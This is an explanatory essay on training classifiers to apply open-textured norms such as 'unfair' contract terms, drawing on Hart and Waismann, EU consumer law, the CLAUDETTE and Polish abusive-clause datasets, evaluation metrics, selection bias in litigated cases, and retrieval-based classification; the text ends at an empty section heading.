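# Learning vague behavioral norms for AI from registers of decided cases

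## What would it mean to learn a norm from decided cases?

Law and ordinary morality forbid people to be unfair, negligent or manipulative, but none of these words has a definition complete enough to decide every case. In law, courts and regulators supply much of the missing content by ruling on one set of facts or one contract clause at a time. Each ruling produces an adjudicated case, which lawyers consult when something similar comes up. Some authorities publish a list of their adjudicated cases, called a register, for others to consult or apply.

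Learning a norm from a register means giving a computer program the listed cases and their verdicts and having it work out which verdict a new case should get. The idea appeals to AI developers, who may want a chatbot not to manipulate its users but be unable to define manipulation exactly. A register would give them examples that someone with authority has already decided. The best-developed trials come from consumer law, where researchers have trained programs to spot unfair contract clauses using sources such as a Polish register of forbidden clauses and terms of service annotated by the CLAUDETTE project.

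### Open texture

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty open texture. A term is open-textured if its definition and past use do not settle in advance how it applies to unforeseen cases. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, in a paper against the view that observation can conclusively verify a statement about the world. Suppose somebody checks that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and making it purr, but the creature later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate P as open-textured if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*.

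This is different from ambiguity. *The representation of context* (Franklin, 2003) repeats an old example from machine translation, "The box is in the pen", which is hard for a computer to interpret because "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for animals. Both meanings are settled, and the reader only has to pick the right one.

Vagueness is more similar to open texture. Waismann's examples were "heap" and "pink", words whose use fluctuates even for everyday objects. He thought more accurate rules could remedy this. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest that people could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. Such rules can't remedy open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will come from. "Mother" was not a vague word, but medicine has since made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third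 to bring it up, and the old usage does not determine which of them is the mother. Philosophers still disagree about how to distinguish open texture from vagueness. Waismann called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness, but Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, rejects both that description and Waismann's account of vagueness. The difference in remedy matters for registers because a regulator can fix a vague threshold by naming a number, but cannot rule in advance on a case that nobody has imagined.

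The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. In a 1958 passage that Zeifert (2020) reprints in *Rethinking Hart*, Hart wrote that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. He explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rule-makers cannot foresee all the facts, so their aims are unsettled too. Whoever banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, but never considered whether to choose quiet over a child's electric toy car. Somebody has to make that choice when the toy turns up, and the decision settles a little more of what "vehicle"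 means in that rule.

Hart's cases are ordinary compared with Waismann's bizarre ones, and scholars including Bix (1991) have concluded that they were writing about different things. Zeifert treats the difference as one of degree, with Hart's toy cars at one end of a scale and Waismann's giant cats at the other. Contract clauses belong near Hart's end because a new one is rarely strange, though it may combine familiar features in a way no court has considered.

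Even cases in the core can be hard to decide. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked what should happen if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order (the passage is reproduced on Harvard's *Legal Theory* course page) and is clearly a vehicle in everyday speech, but on a pedestal it doesn't disturb anyone's peace. Fuller took Hart to base the core on the ordinary meaning of single words (Schauer 2008), and the truck was his counterexample. If Fuller was right, someone who knows which objects people call vehicles but not what the rule is for will sometimes get easy cases wrong too.

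Hart also gave an example about teaching that closely resembles learning from a register. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son to look, because this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to guess which parts of the performance count, such as whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. On Hart's account, he manages because he already knows roughly what adults care about and what kind of occasion church is. A program that learns from a register is in the second boy's position. It has many examples instead of one, which helps it rule out bad guesses, but it is unclear how much of his background knowledge it shares.

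Hart argued that the first boy, who has a rule in words, escapes these difficulties only in plain cases. In borderline cases, a person applying a verbal rule has to ask whether the new case resembles the plain one "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects, much as a judge does with a precedent. Early builders of legal software met the same problem. *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, by Bench-Capon and Visser, describes programs of the 1980s that encoded statutes as logical definitions. The logic worked because the programs left every open-textured condition to the user, who had to say, for instance, whether somebody had shown good cause for a late claim.

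### "Unfair" and "manipulative"

European Union law defines "unfair" for consumer contracts in Article 3(1) of a 1993 directive, whose current wording is in EUR-Lex's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (2022). The article covers terms that the consumer did not individually negotiate, which in practice means most of the small print. Such a term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes "a significant imbalance ..." to the consumer's detriment. Under Article 4, the judge must consider the nature of the goods or services, all the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, and its other terms. The test does not apply to the main subject matter of the contract or the adequacy of the price, provided the contract words these plainly.

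None of this removes the open texture. The preamble of *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) explains that a seller may satisfy good faith by dealing "fairly and equitably" with the other party, but that phrase is about as vague as "good faith". An annex is more helpful. It lists seventeen kinds of term that may be unfair, but the list is indicative and non-exhaustive, so a court can find a listed kind of term fair and an unlisted one unfair. Item (j), for example, covers terms that let a seller alter the contract unilaterally without a valid reason specified in it. A later paragraph of the annex makes an exception for unilateral changes to contracts of indeterminate duration, provided that the seller gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave.

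The courts have since added much detail. The Court of Justice of the European Union's fact sheet of leading judgments, *Unfair Terms* (2023), shows how.

- In *Aziz* (2013), on a Spanish mortgage, the Court held that a judge looking for an imbalance should compare the contract with the national rules that would apply if the parties had agreed nothing on the point.
- In *Constructora Principado* (2014), a contract made a home buyer pay a municipal tax that by law fell on the seller. The Court held that an imbalance can be significant even if the sum is small beside the price, because a serious enough worsening of the consumer's legal position suffices.
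- In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), on gas prices, it held that a customer's right to cancel after a price change must be one that the customer can really use, which is not so where there is no real possibility of changing supplier.

The gas case implies that a contract's wording alone can't always determine whether it is unfair. Two contracts with the same wording could deserve different verdicts because customers can switch suppliers in one market but not in the other.

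The Court of Justice supplies criteria of this kind, and national courts decide whether a given clause is unfair under them. National wording also differs. Under the Polish civil code, which the Court quoted in *I.W. and R.W. v Bank BPH S.A. and Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich* (2021), the test is whether a term is contrary to good practice and grossly infringes the consumer's interests. Occasionally a court sets a precise rule for one type of term. Spain's Supreme Court, for example, treats default interest in consumer loans as unfair if it is more than two percentage points above the ordinary rate. That rule settles the question for many loans, but "unfair" remains as vague as before for other terms.

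The everyday sense of "manipulative" is enough for now, although the EU's AI Act has its own legal language on manipulation. To manipulate people is, roughly, to steer their choices by getting around their judgment instead of informing or persuading them. A shop's website that shows a countdown to the end of a sale, and restarts it whenever the page reloads, is a plain case. Hart's penumbra covers cases that share some features of the plain case but lack others, such as an accurate countdown that is large, red and flashing, or a chatbot that responds to a lonely user's attempt to log off by saying it will miss him.

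### Training and scoring a classifier

Lawyers learn from the reasons in past cases as well as the results. Savelka and Ashley (2021), in *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models*, give the example of two restaurants with one owner. Whether they form a single "enterprise" under an American statute depends on whether they have a "common business purpose". A lawyer who searches old judgments for that phrase finds courts holding that neither common ownership nor a joint profit motive is enough.

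Supervised learning, in its simplest form, uses only the results. The developer collects examples, each labeled with its verdict, here "unfair" or "fair". A basic classifier, the program trained on these examples, might keep a numerical weight for every word. During training it adjusts the weights until the clauses labeled unfair tend to get high totals and the others low ones. It then flags any new clause whose total passes a set threshold. Modern classifiers use much richer representations of text than word weights, but people train and score them in the same general way.

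The developer tests the classifier on labeled clauses that were not in its training data. Here are ten invented examples. Suppose training has given high weights to phrases such as "may change", "at any time", "sole discretion" and "no liability".

| Clause | Recorded verdict | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company may change any term without giving a reason. | unfair | unfair | hit |
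| The company accepts no liability for injuries it causes. | unfair | unfair | hit |
| The company alone may end the contract, at its sole discretion. | unfair | unfair | hit |
| The customer must bring any dispute before the court at the company's head office. | unfair | fair | miss |
| The company may change these terms on 30 days' notice, and the customer may then leave free of charge. | fair | unfair | false alarm |
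| The customer may cancel at any time. | fair | unfair | false alarm |
| The company delivers within five working days. | fair | fair | correct pass |
| The customer may pay by card or bank transfer. | fair | fair | correct pass |
| The company repairs faulty goods free of charge. | fair | fair | correct pass |
| The company sends invoices by e-mail. | fair | fair | correct pass |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. The classifier flagged five clauses and was right about three, so its precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true items that it flagged: three of the four unfair clauses, or 0.75. A developer can usually buy one at the expense of the other, since a program that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision. For this reason researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

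F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The same calculation applies to the "fair" class. The classifier labeled five clauses fair and was right about four (precision 0.80), out of six that were actually fair (recall 0.67), which gives an F1 of 0.73. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.70, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, gives a rare class little weight. If only one clause in a hundred is unfair, a program that labels every clause fair is 99% accurate, but it finds no unfair clauses, so its recall on that class is zero and its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5.

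The scores do not show why the classifier went wrong. It missed the clause about the head-office court because the clause contains none of its trigger phrases. The Court of Justice has held that kind of clause unfair, since a distant court may deter a consumer from defending a small claim. The classifier wrongly flagged the 30-day clause because the phrase "may change" outweighed the notice and the right to leave, though the annex allows for both.

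### Three assumptions

Three assumptions must hold for a good score on test clauses to be evidence that a program can apply the norm to new cases, and all three need to be tested.

One assumption is that the listed cases represent the unlisted ones. Test scores predict performance on future clauses to the extent that those clauses resemble the test set. But a register holds only the clauses that somebody chose to challenge and an authority decided, and businesses keep writing new ones. Hart described doubtful cases as "continually thrown up by nature or human invention".

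Learning from past cases also assumes that the norm keeps its meaning. A program trained on past verdicts learns what "unfair" meant to the people who gave them. But on Hart's account, a court that decides a case in the penumbra settles a question that was open before, so courts' ordinary decisions gradually change the norm even if no legislator changes the text.

The last is that each recorded verdict is the right answer. Bench-Capon and Visser point out that statistical methods treat the outcome as a mathematical function of the facts, so each set of facts gets a single decision, perhaps with a degree of confidence. A final judgment binds the parties, and a lawyer may call it right by definition for that reason, but a competent judge can sometimes have reached a different one. Hart made a similar point about regulators who must say what counts as a "fair rate". He denied that the difficult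 cases have one uniquely correct answer, and held that the regulator finds a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

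## Where do the labels in unfair-terms classifiers come from?

CLAUDETTE, the best-known program for spotting unfair contract terms, learned mostly from the opinions of legal scholars, who followed court rulings where they existed and otherwise used their own judgment. The Polish register comes closer to a body of precedent, because courts found every clause on it unfair. However, it contains no clauses that courts upheld, which makes it awkward to learn from.

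### How scholars labeled the CLAUDETTE contracts

To build CLAUDETTE, a team of computer scientists and lawyers collected the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Amazon, Netflix, Tinder and Uber (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, *CLAUDETTE*, 2018). They chose large, established services and took the latest version for European customers. They then searched the contracts, 12,011 sentences in all, for eight types of clause. Five types came from an earlier study by the consumer lawyers Loos and Luzak, and the team added three.

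Lippi and colleagues graded each clause of these types as 1 (clearly fair), 2 (potentially unfair) or 3 (clearly unfair). In Dropbox's terms, for example, they gave a 3 to a sentence that sent disputes to the courts of San Francisco County, and a 1 to the next sentence, which exempted customers whose home country lets them sue locally. The exemption removes much of the harm for a European customer, but the first sentence still counts as unfair in the data. Lippi and colleagues acknowledge that a jurisdiction clause might be fair if the right exceptions follow it.

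The table shows the grading rule for each type and the legal authority that the team gave for it.

| Type of clause | Number | Grading rule | Authority given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | 68 | fair if consumers can sue where they live, clearly unfair if not | the Court of Justice's *Océano* ruling |
| Limitation of liability | 296 | potentially unfair for broad kinds of loss, clearly unfair for physical injury, intentional damage or gross negligence | annex to the EU directive |
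| Unilateral change | 188 | always potentially unfair | examples in the annex, but no ruling |
| Contract by using | 117 | always potentially unfair | no ruling |
| Choice of law | 70 | fair if it is the law of the consumer's home, otherwise potentially unfair | none |
| Unilateral termination | 236 | potentially unfair if the clause gives reasons, clearly unfair if the company needs no reason or notice | none |
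| Content removal | 118 | same as for termination | none |
| Arbitration | 44 | potentially unfair, but clearly unfair if it takes place outside the consumer's home state or ignores the law | none |

The numbers add up to 1,137, although only 1,032 sentences contain such a clause, because one sentence can belong to several types.

Only the jurisdiction rule rests on a named judgment, *Océano* (2000), in which the Court of Justice ruled against clauses that send disputes to the courts where the company has its head office. Spanish companies had sold encyclopedias on installments under contracts that sent every dispute to the courts of Barcelona, where the companies had their offices but none of the customers they sued lived. Jurisdiction clauses make up 68 of the 1,137, or 6%. Lippi and colleagues also regard it as settled that a company cannot exclude its liability for gross negligence.

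Lippi and colleagues had less legal guidance for the other types of clause. Under "contract by using" clauses, such as Spotify's, people accept the terms merely by using the service. The researchers thought there was a good argument against these clauses, but they graded them all 2 because the Court of Justice had never assessed one. They gave unilateral-change clauses the same grade, writing that the Court had not ruled on those either. That claim is slightly too strong, since the Court's ruling in *RWE Vertrieb* concerned a gas supplier that raised prices on its own authority, but it may be right about online services. For termination and content removal, the researchers drew the line between grades 2 and 3 themselves and cited no court that had drawn it. The line is sensible, and the annex has a similar item on open-ended contracts that a seller can end without reasonable notice.

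The team acknowledges that a clause is unfair with absolute certainty only once a competent institution, such as a national court, has ruled that it is. This is one reason they call the clauses "potentially" unfair. A lawyer who wants to challenge a company's terms has to choose the contracts, search them for suspicious clauses, assess those clauses and draft the case. The team wanted to automate only the search. A scholar's suspicion is a good label for that purpose, but it is weaker evidence of what a court would decide.

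Training then merged grades 2 and 3, so the program only had to predict whether a sentence contained a clause with either grade. The "no" group therefore mixes clauses that the scholars judged clearly fair with thousands of sentences that they did not grade because these had nothing to do with the eight types. It would also include any unfair clause of a ninth type. Drawzeski, Galassi and colleagues later used nine categories to annotate 25 documents in four languages for *A Corpus for Multilingual Analysis of Online Terms of Service*.

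People who reuse the data can easily forget that a sentence not labeled unfair isn't necessarily fair. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) turned the CLAUDETTE sentences into a benchmark for legal language models and described the negative examples as clearly fair clauses. But their example of one only announces that a section contains service-specific terms in addition to the general ones, which is neither fair nor unfair.

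### What the CLAUDETTE scores measure

Lippi and colleagues dropped sentences shorter than five words, which left 9,414, 11% of them positive. They tested their programs on each contract in turn, training on four fifths of the other contracts and using the remaining fifth to choose settings. A program therefore could not do well by memorizing other parts of the test contract. It could still be trained on a sister company's contract, which may share wording with the test contract, since the corpus includes Facebook as well as Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook owned.

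| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five systems | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| Eight word-based classifiers, one per clause type | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| One word-based classifier | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Neural network that reads words in sequence | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |

The scores are averages over the 50 contracts, so F1 differs slightly from the value calculated from the other two columns. The best system found about 80% of the marked sentences in an average contract, and about 83% of its flags were right. Its recall was highest for jurisdiction clauses, at 89.7%, and lowest for unilateral changes, at 76.6%. Jurisdiction is the only type with a named ruling behind it, but such clauses also tend to use stock wording, which could explain the result just as well. The word pairs that best separated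 the two classes included "any time", "sole discretion" and "we may".

Zheng and colleagues gave a language model extra training on about 3.4 million American court decisions and compared it with a similar model that had seen only general text. On the CLAUDETTE sentences, the general model reached an F1 of 0.773, while one version of the legal model scored 0.787 and another 0.750. Legal training helped much more on a different task, identifying what a cited case had held. The comparison is imperfect because the CLAUDETTE labels rest on European law, but it suggests that a program can imitate the labels with little knowledge of case law.

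*AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues, 2022), a later study from the CLAUDETTE project, describes supervised learning as training a system to mimic its examples. Scholars labeled the CLAUDETTE examples, so an F1 of 0.806 measures agreement with those scholars. Judging how good that score is requires knowing how well the scholars agreed with each other, but Lippi and colleagues do not report how many people marked each contract or how often they differed.

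*A dataset on the contents of 100 terms of service* (Palka, Palosz and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer dataset with a more transparent labeling procedure. Two researchers annotated each contract independently, using written instructions based on EU law. When an instruction turned out to be ambiguous, the project's leader and the annotators resolved the point and rechecked the earlier contracts. This should make the labels more consistent, but they still record how researchers apply the law.

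### The Polish register

The entries in Poland's register come from judgments of the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection in Warsaw, which until April 2016 decided whether a clause in a standard contract was abusive, the Polish term for unfair. UOKiK, the Polish competition and consumer authority, says on its archived page *Abusive contract terms* that its president, consumer organizations, consumer ombudsmen, and anyone who had been or might be offered a contract with the clause could bring a case. If the court found the clause abusive and the judgment became final, the clause went into the register. Businesses could then no longer use it with consumers, although courts disagreed about whether the ban applied to companies other than the one that had lost the case.

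UOKiK's *Abusive clauses* explains that the authority's president has decided new cases since 17 April 2016 and publishes those decisions separately. The register continued to take in clauses from older suits, but UOKiK (2026) confirmed in a letter that the register's legal basis would end in April 2026.

The register's first entry dates from 11 June 2002. The register had 5,629 entries on 4 May 2014, according to *Wpływ stosowania klauzul niedozwolonych na ryzyko prawne przedsiębiorców*, a study of the legal risks that such clauses create for businesses. By November 2025 it had 7,786, according to Ziętek (2025), in *Petycja w sprawie przedłużenia funkcjonowania rejestru postanowień wzorców umowy uznanych za niedozwolone*, a citizen's petition to keep the register open.

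An entry gives the text of the clause, the names of the parties, the court, the case number, and the dates of the judgment and the entry. It may not include an explanation of what was wrong with the clause. Bilski (2014), in *Rejestr klauzul niedozwolonych UOKiK wymaga pilnych zmian*, a think tank's critique of the register, quotes one entry that is only a fragment, in which something unspecified is possible only if the goods have not been used. The clause in another entry let a college expel students who were more than 60 days late with their fees. Bilski asks whether a limit of 61 or 100 days would also be abusive, which cannot be determined from the entry. Woźna-Burdziak (2019), in *Unlawful provisions of a contract (abusive clauses)*, also complained about missing reasons, whereas Ziętek writes that very many entries include them. A program that receives only the clause has to infer which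 feature made it abusive.

The register is also repetitive. When Bilski examined its roughly 5,500 entries, almost 650 of them (about 12%) were slightly different wordings of one kind of clause, which sends disputes to the court at the company's head office. If near-copies end up in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well on the test copies by memorizing the training ones.

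A final judgment against a clause does not guarantee that the label fits the same words in another contract. Oponowicz (2014), in *Niedozwolone postanowienia wzorców umów zawieranych z konsumentami*, a review of Polish case law, notes that a company might lose because it never defended itself, even if there were good arguments for its clause. She also imagines a company that uses one contract for both businesses and consumers. The company includes the head-office court clause but states in the next paragraph that it does not apply to consumers. The clause would match an entry in the register but would not harm consumers. The CLAUDETTE team had a similar problem with Dropbox's terms.

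### Where the "safe" examples come from

Ordinary supervised learning needs examples of both clauses ruled unfair and clauses ruled fair. The register contains only the unfair ones, because a company that won its case got no entry. The newer decisions don't supply fair examples either. Woźna-Burdziak explains that the authority's president can declare a clause abusive or discontinue the proceedings, but the law does not provide for a decision that a clause is fair. A consumer can still challenge the clause in court after the president drops a case.

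The "safe" labels in the Polish Abusive Clauses dataset come from annotators. Augustyniak, Tagowski and colleagues (2022), in *This is the way*, built the dataset with the consumer authority as part of a set of tests for Polish language models. It draws on more than 700 contracts and contains 4,129 abusive and 5,127 safe fragments. According to the dataset's online description, *PAC*, hired annotators made the annotations. A "safe" label is therefore an annotator's opinion and does not mean that a court upheld the fragment. The description's example of an abusive fragment comes from a loan agreement that treats any letter or e-mail from the lender as delivered but requires borrowers to report a new address in person.

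The best model that Augustyniak and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of about 0.87, but abusive examples are much more common in their data than in the CLAUDETTE contracts. Abusive fragments make up 45% of their training set, 70% of their development set (used to adjust models) and 32% of their test set, compared with 11% of the CLAUDETTE sentences. This difference greatly affects precision, the share of flagged fragments that are actually abusive. Suppose a program catches 85% of abusive fragments and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 32% of the fragments are abusive, its precision is 0.80. If only 11% are, its precision falls to 0.51.

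### Learning from violations alone

Developers can also leave the unlisted clauses unlabeled and use positive-unlabeled learning, which learns from confirmed examples of one class together with examples whose class is unknown. Here the listed clauses are confirmed as unfair, and clauses from ordinary contracts could be fair or unfair. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed a simple method in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). They used it to look for records that belonged in a specialized protein database but were missing from it, which is much like looking for unfair clauses that nobody has listed.

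The developer first trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish listed clauses from unlisted ones. For each clause it produces a listing score, an estimate of the probability that a clause with those features is on the list. Since only unfair clauses can get onto the list, this probability has two factors:

P(listed | features) = P(unfair | features) × P(listed | unfair, features)

Elkan and Noto assume that the last factor is the same for every unfair clause, as if a lottery had decided which ones to list. If we call this constant c, then

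P(listed | features) = c × P(unfair | features)

and dividing the listing score by c gives the probability that the clause is unfair.

Suppose the register lists 50 of 200 unfair clauses. Then c, the share of unfair clauses that are listed, is 50/200, or 0.25. A clause with a listing score of 0.2 has a probability of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 of being unfair. Without dividing by c, a developer who flagged only clauses scoring above 0.5 would flag nothing, because even a certainly unfair clause has a listing score of 0.25.

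In practice nobody knows that there are 200 unfair clauses. Elkan and Noto's main way of estimating c is to hold back some listed clauses from training and average their listing scores. This works if the features of a listed clause leave no doubt that it is unfair, since its score should then equal c. But clauses in Hart's penumbra do leave doubt, so their listing scores are lower than c. They pull the average down, which makes the corrected probabilities too high. If the average in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the clause with a listing score of 0.2 would seem certain to be unfair.

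A more serious problem arises if some kinds of unfair clause are more likely to be listed than others. Suppose that 100 of the 200 unfair clauses concern jurisdiction, and the register lists 45 of them. The other 100 concern unilateral changes, and it lists only 5. Overall c is still 0.25, but an obviously unfair jurisdiction clause now has a listing score of 0.45, which the correction turns into an impossible probability of 1.8. An equally unfair change clause has a listing score of 0.05 and a corrected probability of 0.2, so the program would probably not flag it. When c is constant, the correction does not change the order of the clauses, so a lawyer who only wants to read the most suspicious ones first does not need it. Unequal chances of listing make that order wrong as well.

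### Which clauses reach judgment

People choose which disputes to pursue and which to settle, so litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes. The classic analysis is *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the two settle if a deal is better for both than a trial.

Suppose a plaintiff claims €10,000, a trial would cost each side €2,000, and settling is free. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 90%, the plaintiff expects to gain €7,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose €11,000, so both would be better off settling for any amount in between. If instead the plaintiff puts the chance at 75% and the defendant puts it at 30%, the plaintiff will accept no less than €5,500 and the defendant will pay no more than €5,000, so they go to court.

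Such large disagreements are most likely when a case could go either way. Priest and Klein concluded that clear cases tend to settle and that courts see an unusual number of close ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials that plaintiffs win should approach 50% as the parties' estimates become more accurate. A company that fears a precedent has more at stake than a single customer, which moves the share away from 50%. A register formed this way would have too many borderline clauses and too few blatant ones, because companies would settle the cases they were sure to lose.

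Later work disputes how general these predictions are. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996), Steven Shavell showed that if one side has private information, plaintiffs can win any share of trials. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is only partial, so the share of cases that plaintiffs win can still reveal something about the law. These replies are good reasons not to assume that judgments cluster around the borderline or that they are useless as evidence. But they don't justify Elkan and Noto's assumption that an unfair clause's chance of being listed doesn't depend on its features.

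The Polish register seems to have the opposite bias from what Priest and Klein's model predicts. Bilski explains that Polish law did not allow the parties to settle these cases in court, or the company to concede, so even a company that had willingly dropped its clause had to go through the proceedings. The number of suits rose from 3,909 in 2010 to 41,016 in 2013. Oponowicz doubts that contracts were getting worse nearly that fast, and suspects that many plaintiffs were after money. She describes dozens of suits against the same company over the same clause, brought by different plaintiffs with the same lawyer. She also describes offers to withdraw suits for a payment. Bilski reports that some associations asked companies for money before suing, and compares this to blackmail. Plaintiffs like these do best with clauses that are easy to find and that courts are sure to reject, which may be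 why the register has so many copies of the head-office court clause.

Companies that paid early could keep their clauses off the register. The court dealt with 22,545 suits from 2010 to 2013, according to Oponowicz, but in May 2014 the register held only 5,629 entries, including those from before 2010. Appeals and delays must explain some of the gap, and withdrawn suits may explain more. The Warsaw appeal court had also begun to refuse cases about clauses already in the register.

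The register is also uneven across industries. According to Bilski, it had 1,080 clauses from tourism and 388 from banking in early 2014. Travel companies may have written worse contracts than banks, or they may just have been sued more often. These counts can't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither could a program trained on the register.

Some very bad clauses may have no chance of being listed, in which case no correction can recover them from the list. According to Oponowicz, Poland's Supreme Court held that a clause which contradicts a mandatory rule of law cannot be declared abusive. Such a clause is void from the start, so in the court's view it cannot affect the consumer's rights, and there is nothing to test against good practice.

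A researcher could estimate the chance that an unfair clause appears in the register, separately for each industry and type of clause. This would require a random sample of unlisted clauses and someone competent to judge whether they are unfair. Even a fairly small sample would show which kinds of unfair clause the register tends to miss.

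## How does a program turn past cases into a verdict on a new one?

A program can condense the listed cases into numerical weights, find the cases most similar to the new one and count their verdicts, or show those similar cases to a language model and ask it for a verdict. Any of these methods can be applied to a new case such as the clause "We may change these terms at any time", which offers customers neither notice nor a right to leave.

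### Training weights

Suppose a basic classifier flags a clause as unfair if the weights of its phrases add up to more than zero. All the weights start at zero, and the classifier goes through three listed clauses. Whenever it gets one wrong, it adds one point to the weight of each phrase in that clause if the label is "unfair" and subtracts one point if the label is "fair". Computer scientists call this rule the perceptron.

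| Listed clause | Label | Total | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| We may change prices at any time. | unfair | 0, not flagged | "may change" and "at any time" rise to 1 |
| You may cancel at any time. | fair | 1, flagged | "at any time" falls to 0, "may cancel" to −1 |
| We may change the service without notice. | unfair | 1, flagged | none |

The new clause now gets 1 point for "may change" and none for "at any time", so the program flags it. "At any time" has no weight because it occurred in one unfair clause and one fair one.

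CLAUDETTE's word-based classifiers, whose F1 was just under 0.8, set their weights by a more refined rule. Newer classifiers usually start from a language model such as BERT, which has about 110 million weights and has already learned much about language from general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labeled clauses until the model can estimate the probability that a clause is unfair. In *Text to Trust*, Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on the CLAUDETTE sentences and ran it on 937 passages from other websites, of which it flagged 188. One flagged site, Plagramme.com, had a clause much like the example. The clause let the company change its terms at any time, at its sole discretion, by updating the page.

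A trained classifier stores only its weights, so deleting the past cases would not change its verdicts, and it cannot show a reviewer which case supports a flag. A word-based classifier can list the phrases that raised its score, while BERT produces a label and a probability. Juttu and colleagues explain the Plagramme flag by noting that the company need not notify anyone and that users can only accept the change or leave, but this is their own reading of the clause.

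Adding a decision requires more training, which can change the program's verdicts on other clauses. Suppose a court upholds the clause "We may change the delivery date in bad weather." The program in the table would wrongly flag it, and correcting that error would lower the weight of "may change" to 0. The example clause would then also total 0 and pass, although the court's decision did not concern changes to a contract's terms. Another pass through the older cases would raise the weight again, so developers usually keep those cases and retrain on the whole collection.

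### Voting among neighbors

Nearest-neighbor voting keeps the cases themselves. An embedding model converts each listed clause into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores these numbers with the clause and its verdict. When a new clause arrives, the program embeds it too and measures how close it is to each stored one, usually by cosine similarity:

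similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the new clause is at (4, 3), its similarity to a listed clause at (3, 4) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and its similarity to one at (4, −3) is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28.

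The program then takes a fixed number of nearest neighbors, such as five, and adopts the majority verdict. For the example clause, the invented neighbors might be these:

| Listed clause | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company may amend these terms at any time. | 0.96 | unfair |
| We may change these terms at any time on 30 days' notice, and you may then leave free of charge. | 0.93 | fair |
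| The operator may modify the rules at its discretion. | 0.90 | unfair |
| We may change our prices at any time. | 0.87 | unfair |
| You may change your delivery address at any time. | 0.81 | fair |

The vote is three to two for "unfair". A reviewer reading the neighbors can see that the second offers notice and a free exit, which the new clause lacks, and that the last is about something else. The program only counts votes, so it gives those two clauses the same weight as the others.

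Someone can add a decision by embedding it and putting it in the store, or withdraw one by deleting it. Adding a decision takes no training and affects only the clauses near it. But a new decision has only one vote, and the Polish register has hundreds of near-copies of the head-office court clause. If a higher court upheld such a clause, the old entries would outvote the new ruling until somebody removed them.

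### Showing cases to a language model

Retrieval-augmented prompting starts with a similar search but gives the neighbors to a language model instead of counting them. Löffler, Rey Pizarro and colleagues (2026) built such a system, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Detection of Potentially Abusive Clauses in Chilean Terms of Service*.

1. The program searches its store of labeled clauses by embedding. In the "hybrid" version it also searches by shared words, which helps with rare types of clause and specialized vocabulary.
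2. A second model, called a reranker, compares each of the 15 or so candidates directly with the new clause and picks out up to five.
3. The program writes a prompt that contains instructions, the chosen clauses with their labels, and the new clause with its label left blank.
4. The language model fills in the blank.

Given the five neighbors in the table, a language model could in principle detect that the clause about changing terms was fair because of its notice and exit provisions, and disregard that clause. The model's verdict also depends on whatever it learned about consumer law in its general training.

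The store of cases is the same as for voting, and a reviewer can read the same neighbors. The Chilean system runs in a web browser and shows them beside each flagged clause, with a short explanation and a link to the legal provision that may apply. The explanation is easier to read than a list of neighbors, but even a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its label. As with voting, a new decision can be added to the store without retraining, but it affects a label only if the search finds it and the model follows it. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) presents another design, which links clauses to stored legal reasons.

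### The Polish authority's tool

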